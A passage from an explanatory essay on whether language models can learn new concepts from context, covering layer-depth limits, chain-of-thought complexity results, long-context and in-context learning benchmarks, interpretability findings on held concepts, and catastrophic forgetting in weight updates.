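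Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs 30 of them to turn the textbook's definition of a matrix into something usable, 30 more to get to matrix multiplication, and another 30 to get to eigenvectors (the numbers are invented). The model then first represents the concept of an eigenvector at layer 90. The key-value cache stores this result, so the model doesn't have to repeat the work for later tokens, but only layers above 90 can use it. That leaves ten layers at each later token to do anything with eigenvectors. Diagonalisation, a technique that builds on them, might need 120 layers, more than the model has.

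On this account, a model that learned linear algebra in training has a large practical advantage over one that has it only in its context. The first model's weights can turn the word "eigenvector" into the concept within the first few layers, which leaves nearly the whole network for using it.

Writing gets around the limit on steps, since each new token starts another pass, but the only thing that gets from the top of the network back to the bottom is the choice of token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that choice carries at most

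$$\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits},$$

whereas the vector at the top layer consists of thousands of numbers. The concept at layer 90 cannot move down. Only words about it can, and the bottom layers then have to make sense of the words.

### Can the model write itself a better textbook?

One commenter replied to Byrnes that a model could learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Suppose a well-chosen sentence lets the model reach the concept of a matrix by layer 5 instead of layer 30, and another lets it reach multiplication by layer 10. It might then reach eigenvectors by layer 15, leaving 85 more layers. The cache would hold a rich version of each concept at a low layer, perhaps at the full stop that ends the explanation, and the model could look it up there when processing later tokens. The cache would then work much like updated weights.

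The commenter thought that trial-and-error training could teach a model to do this. The model might learn to write several explanations of the same idea, notice when one isn't working, and try another. He admitted that current models are bad at this and that the training is inefficient. But he said that human progress in linear algebra was also slow and messy, and consisted mostly of a handful of important contributions.

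Byrnes answered that the model's notes only make the textbook longer, and the textbook already contains its author's best explanations. The model still processes all of the text afresh on every forward pass, with the same weights. He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. Another participant found this convincing, and doubted that anyone could fit the long chain of changes in a learner's brain into about ten steps of concept formation.

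The disagreement is therefore about whether such a text exists. Byrnes's claim is very strong because it covers every text that anyone or anything could write. Textbook authors write for people, not for the lower layers of a network. Nobody has measured how many layers a new concept uses, or how many a better explanation would save.

In each pass, a model only has to understand enough of the subject to choose a good next token. To check that $(1, 2)$ is an eigenvector of the matrix for the migrating birds, it can write out $0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1$ and then $0.2 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2$, and each step needs only arithmetic and a rule from the book. Byrnes grants that a model could in principle carry out any computation in its context window without understanding it. Deciding to look for an eigenvector when the question is about birds is harder to split into small steps. A model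 could try one idea after another in writing until something worked, but that might take far too long.

### Learning without changing the weights

A cache can act exactly like updated weights, at least for very simple learning. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that one layer of a simplified transformer can produce the same output as one step of training.

Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to predict $y$ for a new $x$. An ordinary learning program might use the rule $y = wx$, start with $w = 0$, and adjust $w$ to reduce the average squared error over the $N$ pairs. One step of size $\eta$ gives

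$$w = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction is} \qquad wx = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i x).$$

The last expression is a sum of the example answers $y_i$, each multiplied by a number that compares its $x_i$ with the new $x$. Attention, the operation that mixes information between tokens, computes sums of this form. With the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and a step size of 0.4, the learning program gets $w = 2$ and predicts 6 for $x = 3$. A suitable attention layer also gives 6, without any change to its own weights.

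Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on tasks like this learned to do almost exactly the same thing. Deeper ones behaved like several steps of training, and some did better than the same number of ordinary steps. But if each layer is equivalent to roughly one update, a pass through 100 layers is equivalent to roughly 100. The deep Q network needed about a million, which is why Byrnes's concession about in-context learning extends only to a minute.

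### What mathematicians have proved about writing

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, can settle part of the dispute. For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a written list gives $n$ swaps of the cups. A person would find the ball by going through the swaps in order. A transformer that has to answer immediately must process the whole list in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

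In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens before answering. Earlier proofs had shown that without these tokens, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using gates that take a majority vote. Tracking the cups is probably not one of these problems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this as a widely held conjecture about reorderings of five objects. The problem becomes easy if the model can write down the ball's position after every swap.

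| Tokens written before answering an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Little more |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the cups |
| Any power of $n$, such as $n^3$ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can |

The last row comes from a survey of this research, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). The survey reports that a proof now covers softmax attention, the widely used type.

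To prove results like the last two, mathematicians design a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To find out what is on the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the past movements, finds the last time the machine was in the same place, and looks up what it wrote there. The computation can go on for as long as necessary, even though the weights never change, every pass reads the record afresh, and each token carries only a few bits. So, in principle, rereading the record on every pass and having a 17-bit channel don't stop a model from building on its own earlier work.

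These proofs do not show that a real model would manage it. The mathematicians choose the weights themselves, so the proofs don't establish whether training would find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting such results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field. Merrill and Sabharwal also idealise some details of the network, and they expect the number of passes in the polynomial case to be impractical for a large model.

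The negative results have their own limits. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, so the claim that a polynomial amount of writing adds any power is a conjecture, although most theorists believe it. The results also concern inputs that grow without limit. A linear algebra textbook has a fixed length, and no theorem establishes whether 100 layers are enough to understand it.

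### A model that has never seen a computer

The closest thing to Byrnes's experiment so far uses a model trained on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the model, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Digital computers did not exist then, so the model should know nothing about programming.

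Levine and colleagues tested whether such models could learn Python, a modern programming language, from examples. They compared pairs of models of various sizes on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Both models in a pair had the same design, but one had trained on old text and the other on the web. Each model had a few randomly chosen Python functions in its context window and got credit for a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct. This scoring is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt will solve the problem $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of the time.

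The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily with more training computation. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to an example in the context.

Their best-known success was on a problem called decode_shift. The model was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f", and asked to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

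The result may show understanding, but the model could have got that understanding from its training. People used ciphers of this kind in ancient Rome, and old arithmetic books explain that subtraction undoes addition. Only the notation was new. With 100 attempts, the model could also have found the one-character change partly by luck. The result is reasonable evidence that a model can apply an old concept in an unfamiliar notation, which is less than learning a new concept from a book.

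The models' failures are equally hard to interpret. They saw a handful of functions rather than a textbook. In the published example, the model completes the function without first writing out its reasoning, so the test gives little evidence about whether doing so would have helped. The old text was also of poor quality because software had transcribed it from scanned pages. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, or 70% after simple cleaning. A weak model might fail to learn Python even if in-context learning had no deeper limit.

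Another problem is leakage of later text into the training data, for instance through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. The 13-billion-weight model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If it solved a difficult programming problem, critics could reasonably ask whether some code had leaked in too.

Larger models would make a better test. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. They also estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The GPT-3-level model does not seem to have appeared on schedule. In June, the largest model compared in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) was still the 13-billion-weight model, and *Chronologic* (2026), a test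 of how well models represent the past, still used it in September.

None of these models is suitable for testing Byrnes's own example, because Cayley published his main paper on matrices in 1858 and the earliest cutoff in the June comparison is 1875. The model with that cutoff also has only 1.2 billion weights.

### A test made of invented knowledge

A different approach is to keep the strongest models and give them material they cannot have seen. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this to test what it calls context learning. (Continual Learning Bench is a separate test.) Experts wrote 500 contexts, spending about 20 hours on each context and its questions. Some describe invented things, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others alter real facts or use very obscure ones. The contexts come with 1,899 tasks, and inputs average about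 10,000 tokens. A model with no access to the contexts solved less than 1% of the tasks, so the material does seem to be new.

The best of the ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Models did best when they could look up and apply explicit rules. All ten solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, but most solved less than 15% of those that introduced a new mathematical formalism, the test's closest equivalent to an unfamiliar linear algebra. The models also did poorly at finding laws in experimental or observational data. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its overall score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, which is some evidence against the idea that more writing would solve the problem.

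These scores understate how much of each task the models get right. Each task has an average of about 17 requirements, and Dou and colleagues count it as solved only if the answer meets every one. A model that met each of 17 requirements 90% of the time, independently, would solve just 17% of the tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same test, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements while solving 22.55% of the tasks.

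They also looked at what the model got wrong. In one example, a long document explains how to record events in a log and says that a missing event number requires the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning". A model that notices the missing number but leaves out the label fails. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single requirement, and in about three quarters of them the missed requirement was a local rule of this kind. When Zhong and colleagues had the model list the document's rules before answering and then check its answer against the list, its score rose to 28.14%. Its lists covered 94% of the rules the graders were looking for. The model could evidently understand most of the rules, but it didn't reliably use them unless it had written them down first.

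This is some evidence that a model can help itself by writing. The gain was about eight percentage points on tasks that involve specialist knowledge or procedures, but only two in the category that includes new formal systems. Byrnes would expect this difference if listing rules helps with obligations but not with concepts. However, that second category also includes games and regulations, and Zhong and colleagues do not report the mathematical tasks separately.

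Newer scores are scarce and come from weak sources. AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench*, an unofficial ranking that lists only three models, puts Tencent's Hy3 first with 23.8%. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that GPT-5.5 had the best result, 22.2%, on a sister test about everyday life. None of these figures is for the strongest models of autumn 2026.

Even a perfect score on CL-bench would not refute Byrnes, because his prediction is about a field in which nearly all the concepts are new and depend on each other. A fictional country's laws may be new, but they still involve courts, contracts and precedents, which are concepts that models have already learned in training.

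### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would compare two strong models, identical except that one had trained on text without linear algebra. That model would get linear algebra textbooks in its context and as much room to write as it could use, and both models would answer the same questions on the subject. If only the model trained on linear algebra could answer them, the difference would show what is lost when knowledge is in the context and not in the weights. If both failed, the questions would have been too hard.

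The questions should also differ in how many new concepts build on one another, with some about matrices alone and others about multiplication, eigenvectors or diagonalisation. If a model's number of layers is the real obstacle, scores should fall as concepts are added, even when the text stays the same length, and models with more layers should get further. If the commenter who replied to Byrnes is right, a model trained to write explanations for itself should recover much of the loss. Separating deeper failures from simple oversights would also help. *CLBench-V* (2026) tries to do this for contexts that include images, with separate levels for finding evidence, applying new information, and learning new knowledge. Giving students the same books and questions would show how much to expect of a capable adult.

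The main difficulty is removing the subject from the training data. Matrices appear throughout physics, statistics and computer science, so a thorough filter would remove much of the material that makes a model good at mathematics, while a careless one would leave hints. Benson-Tilsen had the same problem with angular momentum. Training two large models from scratch would also be very expensive.

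Choosing a younger field would avoid most of the filtering. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether models trained on old text can arrive at later discoveries, such as the results in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Learning the subject from a book should be easier than discovering it. If they can train a model on old text that can do university mathematics, without letting in later material, they could give it a textbook on the theory of computation and set it problems that go beyond the last chapter.

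## How well does a model hold an idea through a long session?

A model that understands an idea near the start of a session may need it again a hundred thousand tokens later. It will then have to use attention to retrieve the idea from the context window and the key-value cache.

### How attention finds earlier material

An attention layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The key is a label by which later tokens can find this one, and the value is the content they can collect. For each new token, the layer compares that token's query $q$ with the keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ of all the tokens so far. A function called softmax turns the comparisons into weights:

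$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

This formula doesn't reduce a token's weight as the token gets older, so one on the first page can get as much weight as one in the previous sentence. Human working memory, by contrast, loses its contents within seconds. But because the weights add up to 1, each added token reduces the weight left for the others. Suppose one token matters and its score is 7 points higher than the others, which all have the same score. Its weight among $n$ tokens is then $e^7/(e^7 + n - 1)$, which is 52% with 1,000 tokens, 1.1% with 100,000 and 0.1% with a million.

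Raising the lead from 7 to 14 would bring the weight back above half at a million tokens, so longer texts need sharper matching but don't make retrieval impossible. Near-duplicates are harder because if a user has rewritten a definition four times, the four outdated versions may match the query almost as well as the current one.

The formula also ignores word order, so developers have to add information about position. Many models use rotary encoding, which rotates parts of each query and key through angles proportional to the token's position, so that the score depends on how far apart two tokens are. If the slowest part makes a quarter turn over the 4,000 tokens of a training text, it makes two full turns over 32,000 tokens, and the model has not been trained on angles beyond the first quarter turn. Developers can scale down the positions so that 32,000 tokens fit within that quarter turn.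 The angle between neighbouring tokens is then only an eighth as large, and the model usually needs more training to tell them apart.

The obvious remedy is to train on long texts, but this takes a lot of computation. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Suitable texts are also scarce. Few documents run to a million tokens, and in many of those that do, the preceding few pages are enough to predict the next word, so the model gets little practice at using earlier text.

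Dario Amodei has given a similar explanation. In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel quotes him as saying that if a company trains a model at a short context length and serves it at a long one, "maybe you get these degradations". Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short training tasks don't carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, since Amodei was talking about amounts of text, and a company can fix that mismatch by training on longer text. Patel's real concern is creating thousands of training tasks that each take months, which would be much harder.

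### Finding a fact and recognising an idea

In early tests of long contexts, a model had to find a sentence hidden in a long text. In 2024, Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia introduced a harder test, RULER, in which models had to find several hidden facts, follow chains of variables and count words. All the models they tested were said to handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length.

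When a question shares words with the hidden fact, its query can easily match the right key. Applying an idea is often harder. The teacher who described the migrating birds never mentioned matrices, and the student had to notice that they were relevant. In 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed most of the shared words in a test called NoLiMa. In one example, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text accuracy.

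Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are out of date. The distinction still matters, and *MWE-ECL* (2026) adds another, between finding a passage and using it. Suppose a farmer keeps tripping over a bucket early in a story, and much later we read that he "kicked the bucket". A model might recall the bucket when asked and still conclude that the farmer has died, because that is what the phrase usually means. The test checks whether a model can recall a distant scenario, which reading it defaults to without the scenario, and whether the scenario changes its decision. It found that models sometimes stick with the usual reading even when they can recall the scenario.

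This matters for new ideas because people often use existing words for them. If a user redefines "distance" at the start of a session, then every time the word comes up, the model has to remember the new definition and avoid reverting to the ordinary one. A larger context window would not help the model avoid the ordinary meaning.

Dependence on wording may not be specific to long contexts. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests for it in knowledge stored in a model's weights, by comparing questions that name a person with questions that replace the name with "the subject". Models did badly on CL-bench even though its inputs were fairly short, so distance within the input can't explain much of that failure.

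Researchers can isolate the effect of length by setting the same task with different amounts of surrounding material. *LOCA-bench* (2026) does this for agents, with contexts from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Even then, the cause of a failure can be unclear. One of its models accepts only about 130,000 tokens, so the software deletes the oldest part of anything longer. If that model fails at 256,000 tokens, it may be because the text it needed was deleted rather than because its attention failed.

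### What researchers have found inside the network

A model's answer shows whether it used an idea at the end, but not whether it kept the idea active until then. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to find out by examining the vectors inside their Claude models.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told models to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. To find a direction that represents aquariums, he asked each model about them, recorded its internal vector, and subtracted the average vector for other topics. He then measured how closely the model's vectors pointed in that direction while it wrote the sentence.

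The model's activations matched the vector for aquariums more closely when Lindsey told it to think about aquariums than when he told it not to. In Claude Opus 4.1, the match was strong at some tokens and weak at others, with no obvious pattern. It had disappeared by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the sentence. The experiment shows that a model can keep a named concept active, at least on and off, while writing about something else. It doesn't show that the model used the concept for anything, since Lindsey only measured the vectors.

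In another experiment, he added a concept's direction to the model's vectors and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injected thought when he had injected nothing. A model can therefore sometimes, though not reliably, report a concept that appears nowhere in its text.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a better instrument called the Jacobian lens. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the model's vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The lens measures how a small change in this vector affects the last layer, at the same token or a later one $t'$, averaged over a thousand texts:

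$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the model's output step gives a list of words that the vector tends to make the model output, now or later. Each word has its own direction. In the middle layers, a few of these directions seem to act as a shared workspace, where one part of the network can store a result that many other parts can use.

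Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to confirm that models can hold a concept in mind. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" topped the lens's list partway through "crookedly". When they told it to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared.

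To find out whether the model uses these representations, the researchers swapped one for another. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as expected in 70% of 50 such questions. The model was therefore using the unspoken concept to get its answer.

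Replacing "France" with "China" in the workspace changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. This is good evidence that some concepts are available for many uses, as an abstract concept should be. The failures mostly involved concepts that had shown up only weakly in the lens, so the lens's limitations may partly explain them.

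The researchers also removed the ten strongest workspace directions at each token. The model could still judge grammar and answer multiple-choice questions, but in the most severe version its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, which suggests that written steps can store some of what the workspace would otherwise hold.

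The workspace doesn't hold much. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six were in the workspace at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the workspace after the model had read only the first few, so it was evidently representing the category rather than the individual words. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

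A model seems to drop an idea and retrieve it when something calls for it, rather than carry it through a session the way a person repeats a phone number to remember it. Gurnee and colleagues found that certain attention heads, which are separate attention operations within a layer, specialise in passing workspace contents between tokens. Disabling 1% of the heads in the workspace layers cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not cause such a drop.

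Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The tests of holding a concept cover only a sentence or a list, which is far shorter than a long session. The basic lens can also identify only concepts that have a single token. New ideas usually have no token of their own, so the lens works least well on them, even though they are the most relevant to this question.

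### Tasks that take people hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time $t$. One can write such a curve as

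$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is 50%, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks.

In May 2026, METR reported a figure of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

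The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 16 hours may take an agent only a few. A model can also fail tasks below its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

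METR's tasks require a model to keep track of its earlier work. A typical long task is like fixing a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A model that finishes such a task has very likely used its earlier findings. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

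The findings a model retains during a long task need not include a new concept. A model can make considerable progress by remembering, for example, that it has already tried restarting the server, and the rest may require only ordinary programming knowledge from its training. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR compares models with people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. The comparison therefore leaves out most of what an experienced employee has learned about a company over the years.

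Much of models' success on long tasks also comes from writing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well they do when they answer without writing out any reasoning. The best, such as GPT-5.5, had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. The tasks differed from METR's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a gap between minutes and hours is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone. The gap fits the evidence from inside the network that models hold little at once and do better when they can write out their steps.

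### Extending one's own code

Software gives a better test of whether a model can build on an idea, because a good design makes later changes easier. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, divided into 196 successive stages. In one problem, an agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds two more programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally another three languages. The later stages will be fairly easy if the agent treats the language as a replaceable part from the start, but if it scatters details about Python throughout the program, it will have to keep rewriting it.

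The instructions describe only what the program must do, and the agent never sees the tests. None of the 15 models completed a problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. Each stage's tests include those from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages when only the tests for new features were counted, and 66.8% when only the tests for features spelled out in the instructions were counted. The strict score therefore greatly understates how much of the work the agents did correctly.

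The quality of the code is more relevant to sustaining an idea. Orlanski and colleagues measure what they call erosion, the tendency for a program's complexity to pile up in a few overgrown functions. They give each function a mass,

$$\text{mass} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}},$$

where complexity is roughly the number of separate paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 2 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the others have 100 between them, so erosion is 67%.

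The agents averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 Python projects written largely by people. Erosion increased over time in 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of the human projects. In one program that had to handle seven command-line options, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote nearly the same pair of branches for each option and never created a function to handle them all. The program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The agent never turned what the cases clearly had in common into a concept it could reuse.

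Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in the human projects. That comparison is less convincing because the steps differ so much in size. A stage adds a whole feature to a small program, while one change to a mature project may affect only a few lines.

How the agents wrote code also depended on their instructions. The standard prompt asked only for a solution, and a prompt that warned against bloated code reduced GPT-5.5's erosion from 49% to 21%, below the human average. So the model could write well-organised code when asked. But with that prompt it passed every test at only 9.2% of stages. Of the three models given the prompt, only GPT-5.4 produced code that improved between the first stage and the last.

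Whether an agent completes a task doesn't establish whether it sustained an idea. An agent can pass every test by adding special cases, or fail because of a misplaced comma in a well-designed program. In SlopCodeBench, each stage also begins without the conversation from the previous stage, so the agent has to infer its earlier thinking from the code. A plan to support more languages, for example, is lost if the code shows no sign of it. Running the same problems with the earlier conversation kept in the context window would show how often agents lose a good design and how often they never had one.

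## What is gained and lost when new knowledge is written into the weights?

An agent that stored its earlier ideas in its weights would not need to infer them from its old code. But changing the weights to store new knowledge can destroy knowledge already there, and a network with only two weights can illustrate why.

### Two weights and two tasks

Suppose a network takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Task A is to output 2 for the input $(1, 1)$. Any two weights that add up to 2 will do, and training happens to find $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. Task B is to output 0 for the input $(1, 0)$, which requires $w_1 = 0 $ but allows any $w_2$.

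The developer now trains the network on task B alone. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, and $x_2$ is 0 in task B, so only $w_1$ changes. The weights end up at $(0, 1)$. The network has learned task B, but for task A it now outputs 1 instead of 2.

The weights $(0, 2)$ would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity for both. It forgot task A because the update rule used only the error on task B, which didn't require raising $w_2$. Large networks can also run out of capacity, but they can forget before that happens.

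The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples in with the new ones. If the developer goes back to task A, training raises both weights equally, from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.5, 1.5)$. Training on task B again returns $w_1$ to 0, leaving $(0, 1.5)$. Repeating both steps gives $(0, 1.75)$. Each repetition halves the remaining error, so the weights approach $(0, 2)$.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the store of old examples has to grow with them. They proposed elastic weight consolidation, which needs no old examples. While the network learns task B, it minimises

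$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the error on task B, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta^*_i$ is its value after task A, and $F_i$ estimates how much task A depends on it. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts.

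One of their tests rotated an agent through ten Atari games, where human-level play on a game scored 1. The agent's total across the games stayed below 1 without the penalty, but with it the agent learned to play several. The agent also had a separate replay store for each game it recognised and a few weights reserved for each game, so the penalty alone does not explain its performance.

The penalty fails in the two-weight network. Both inputs in task A are 1, so $F_1 = F_2 = 1$. The error on task B doesn't depend on $w_2$, so the penalty keeps $w_2$ at 1. If that error is $\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2$, the best value of $w_1$ is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights are $(0.5, 1)$, and the network outputs 1.5 for task A and 0.5 for task B, both wrong. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the error on task A but increases it on task B, and no value of $\lambda$ gives $(0, 2)$.

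The formula treats each weight separately, while task A depends only on their sum. A fuller version has an entry for every pair of weights, which turns the penalty into $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$. That is zero at $(0, 2)$, so the method finds the right answer. For a model with 7 billion weights, the fuller version would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that developers therefore often keep only the diagonal, the part that ignores pairs. The paper proposes an approximation for image generators that needs little compute and keeps a single combination of weights, which would be enough in the two-weight network.

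Replay has proved quite practical for language models. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, taught a model several sets of material one after another. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of the first set, compared with 84.8% when they also replayed a sample of the earlier material alongside each new set. Even with replay, learning in sequence was less effective than learning everything together. A model trained on 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them, while one that learned them in sequence recalled 31%.

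### Networks that stop learning

A network that keeps training can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) with a long series of image tasks. In each task, a network had to tell apart a different pair of object types, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average. Networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a network with no hidden layers.

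Part of the explanation is that units in the network stop responding. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training makes a unit's total input negative for every example, small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so training gets no signal that could revive it. In one of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk for about 3 million steps and then got worse. By 20 million steps, most of the network's units had gone dormant and the robot failed every time, although the task had not changed.

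Their remedy is continual backpropagation. It trains the network in the usual way but also keeps a usefulness score $u$ for each unit. As *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) explains, the score is a running average based on the unit's output $h$ and its outgoing weights $w_k$:

$$u \leftarrow \eta\, u + (1 - \eta)\, |h| \sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $\eta$ is slightly below 1. Every so often, the algorithm resets a unit with a low score to random values, much like those it had before training. In a test where a network had to learn more and more classes of image, this eliminated the loss of plasticity. A much older technique, a penalty that keeps all the weights small, also worked well on the series of image pairs.

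These experiments measured whether a network could still learn, and they provide little evidence about whether it remembered. In the test with a growing number of classes, Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old images so that forgetting would not confuse the results. Sutton's claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" therefore goes beyond this evidence. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the episode, he expects the cure to come from the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

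The published algorithm might even make forgetting worse. The usefulness score is an average over recent inputs, so a unit that matters only for linear algebra will have a low score after months without any. The algorithm may then reset it. Sutton and Javed may have a way to protect such units, but the 2024 experiments don't test one.

As of 2024, nobody had run a systematic test on large language models, because one training run cost millions of dollars. Liu and colleagues have since seen something similar on a small scale. One of their models, with 8 billion weights, learned six sets of material with replay and retained at least 94% of what it had first learned from each. But its score on each new set, measured just after learning it, fell from 0.76 for the first to 0.38 for the last. Their method limits how much each weight can change, so dormant units may not be the reason for the decline.

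### Learning from the model's own answers

Developers usually teach a finished model something new by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train many versions of a small language model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning scored almost as well on these benchmarks as they had before training, while the fine-tuned ones scored considerably worse.

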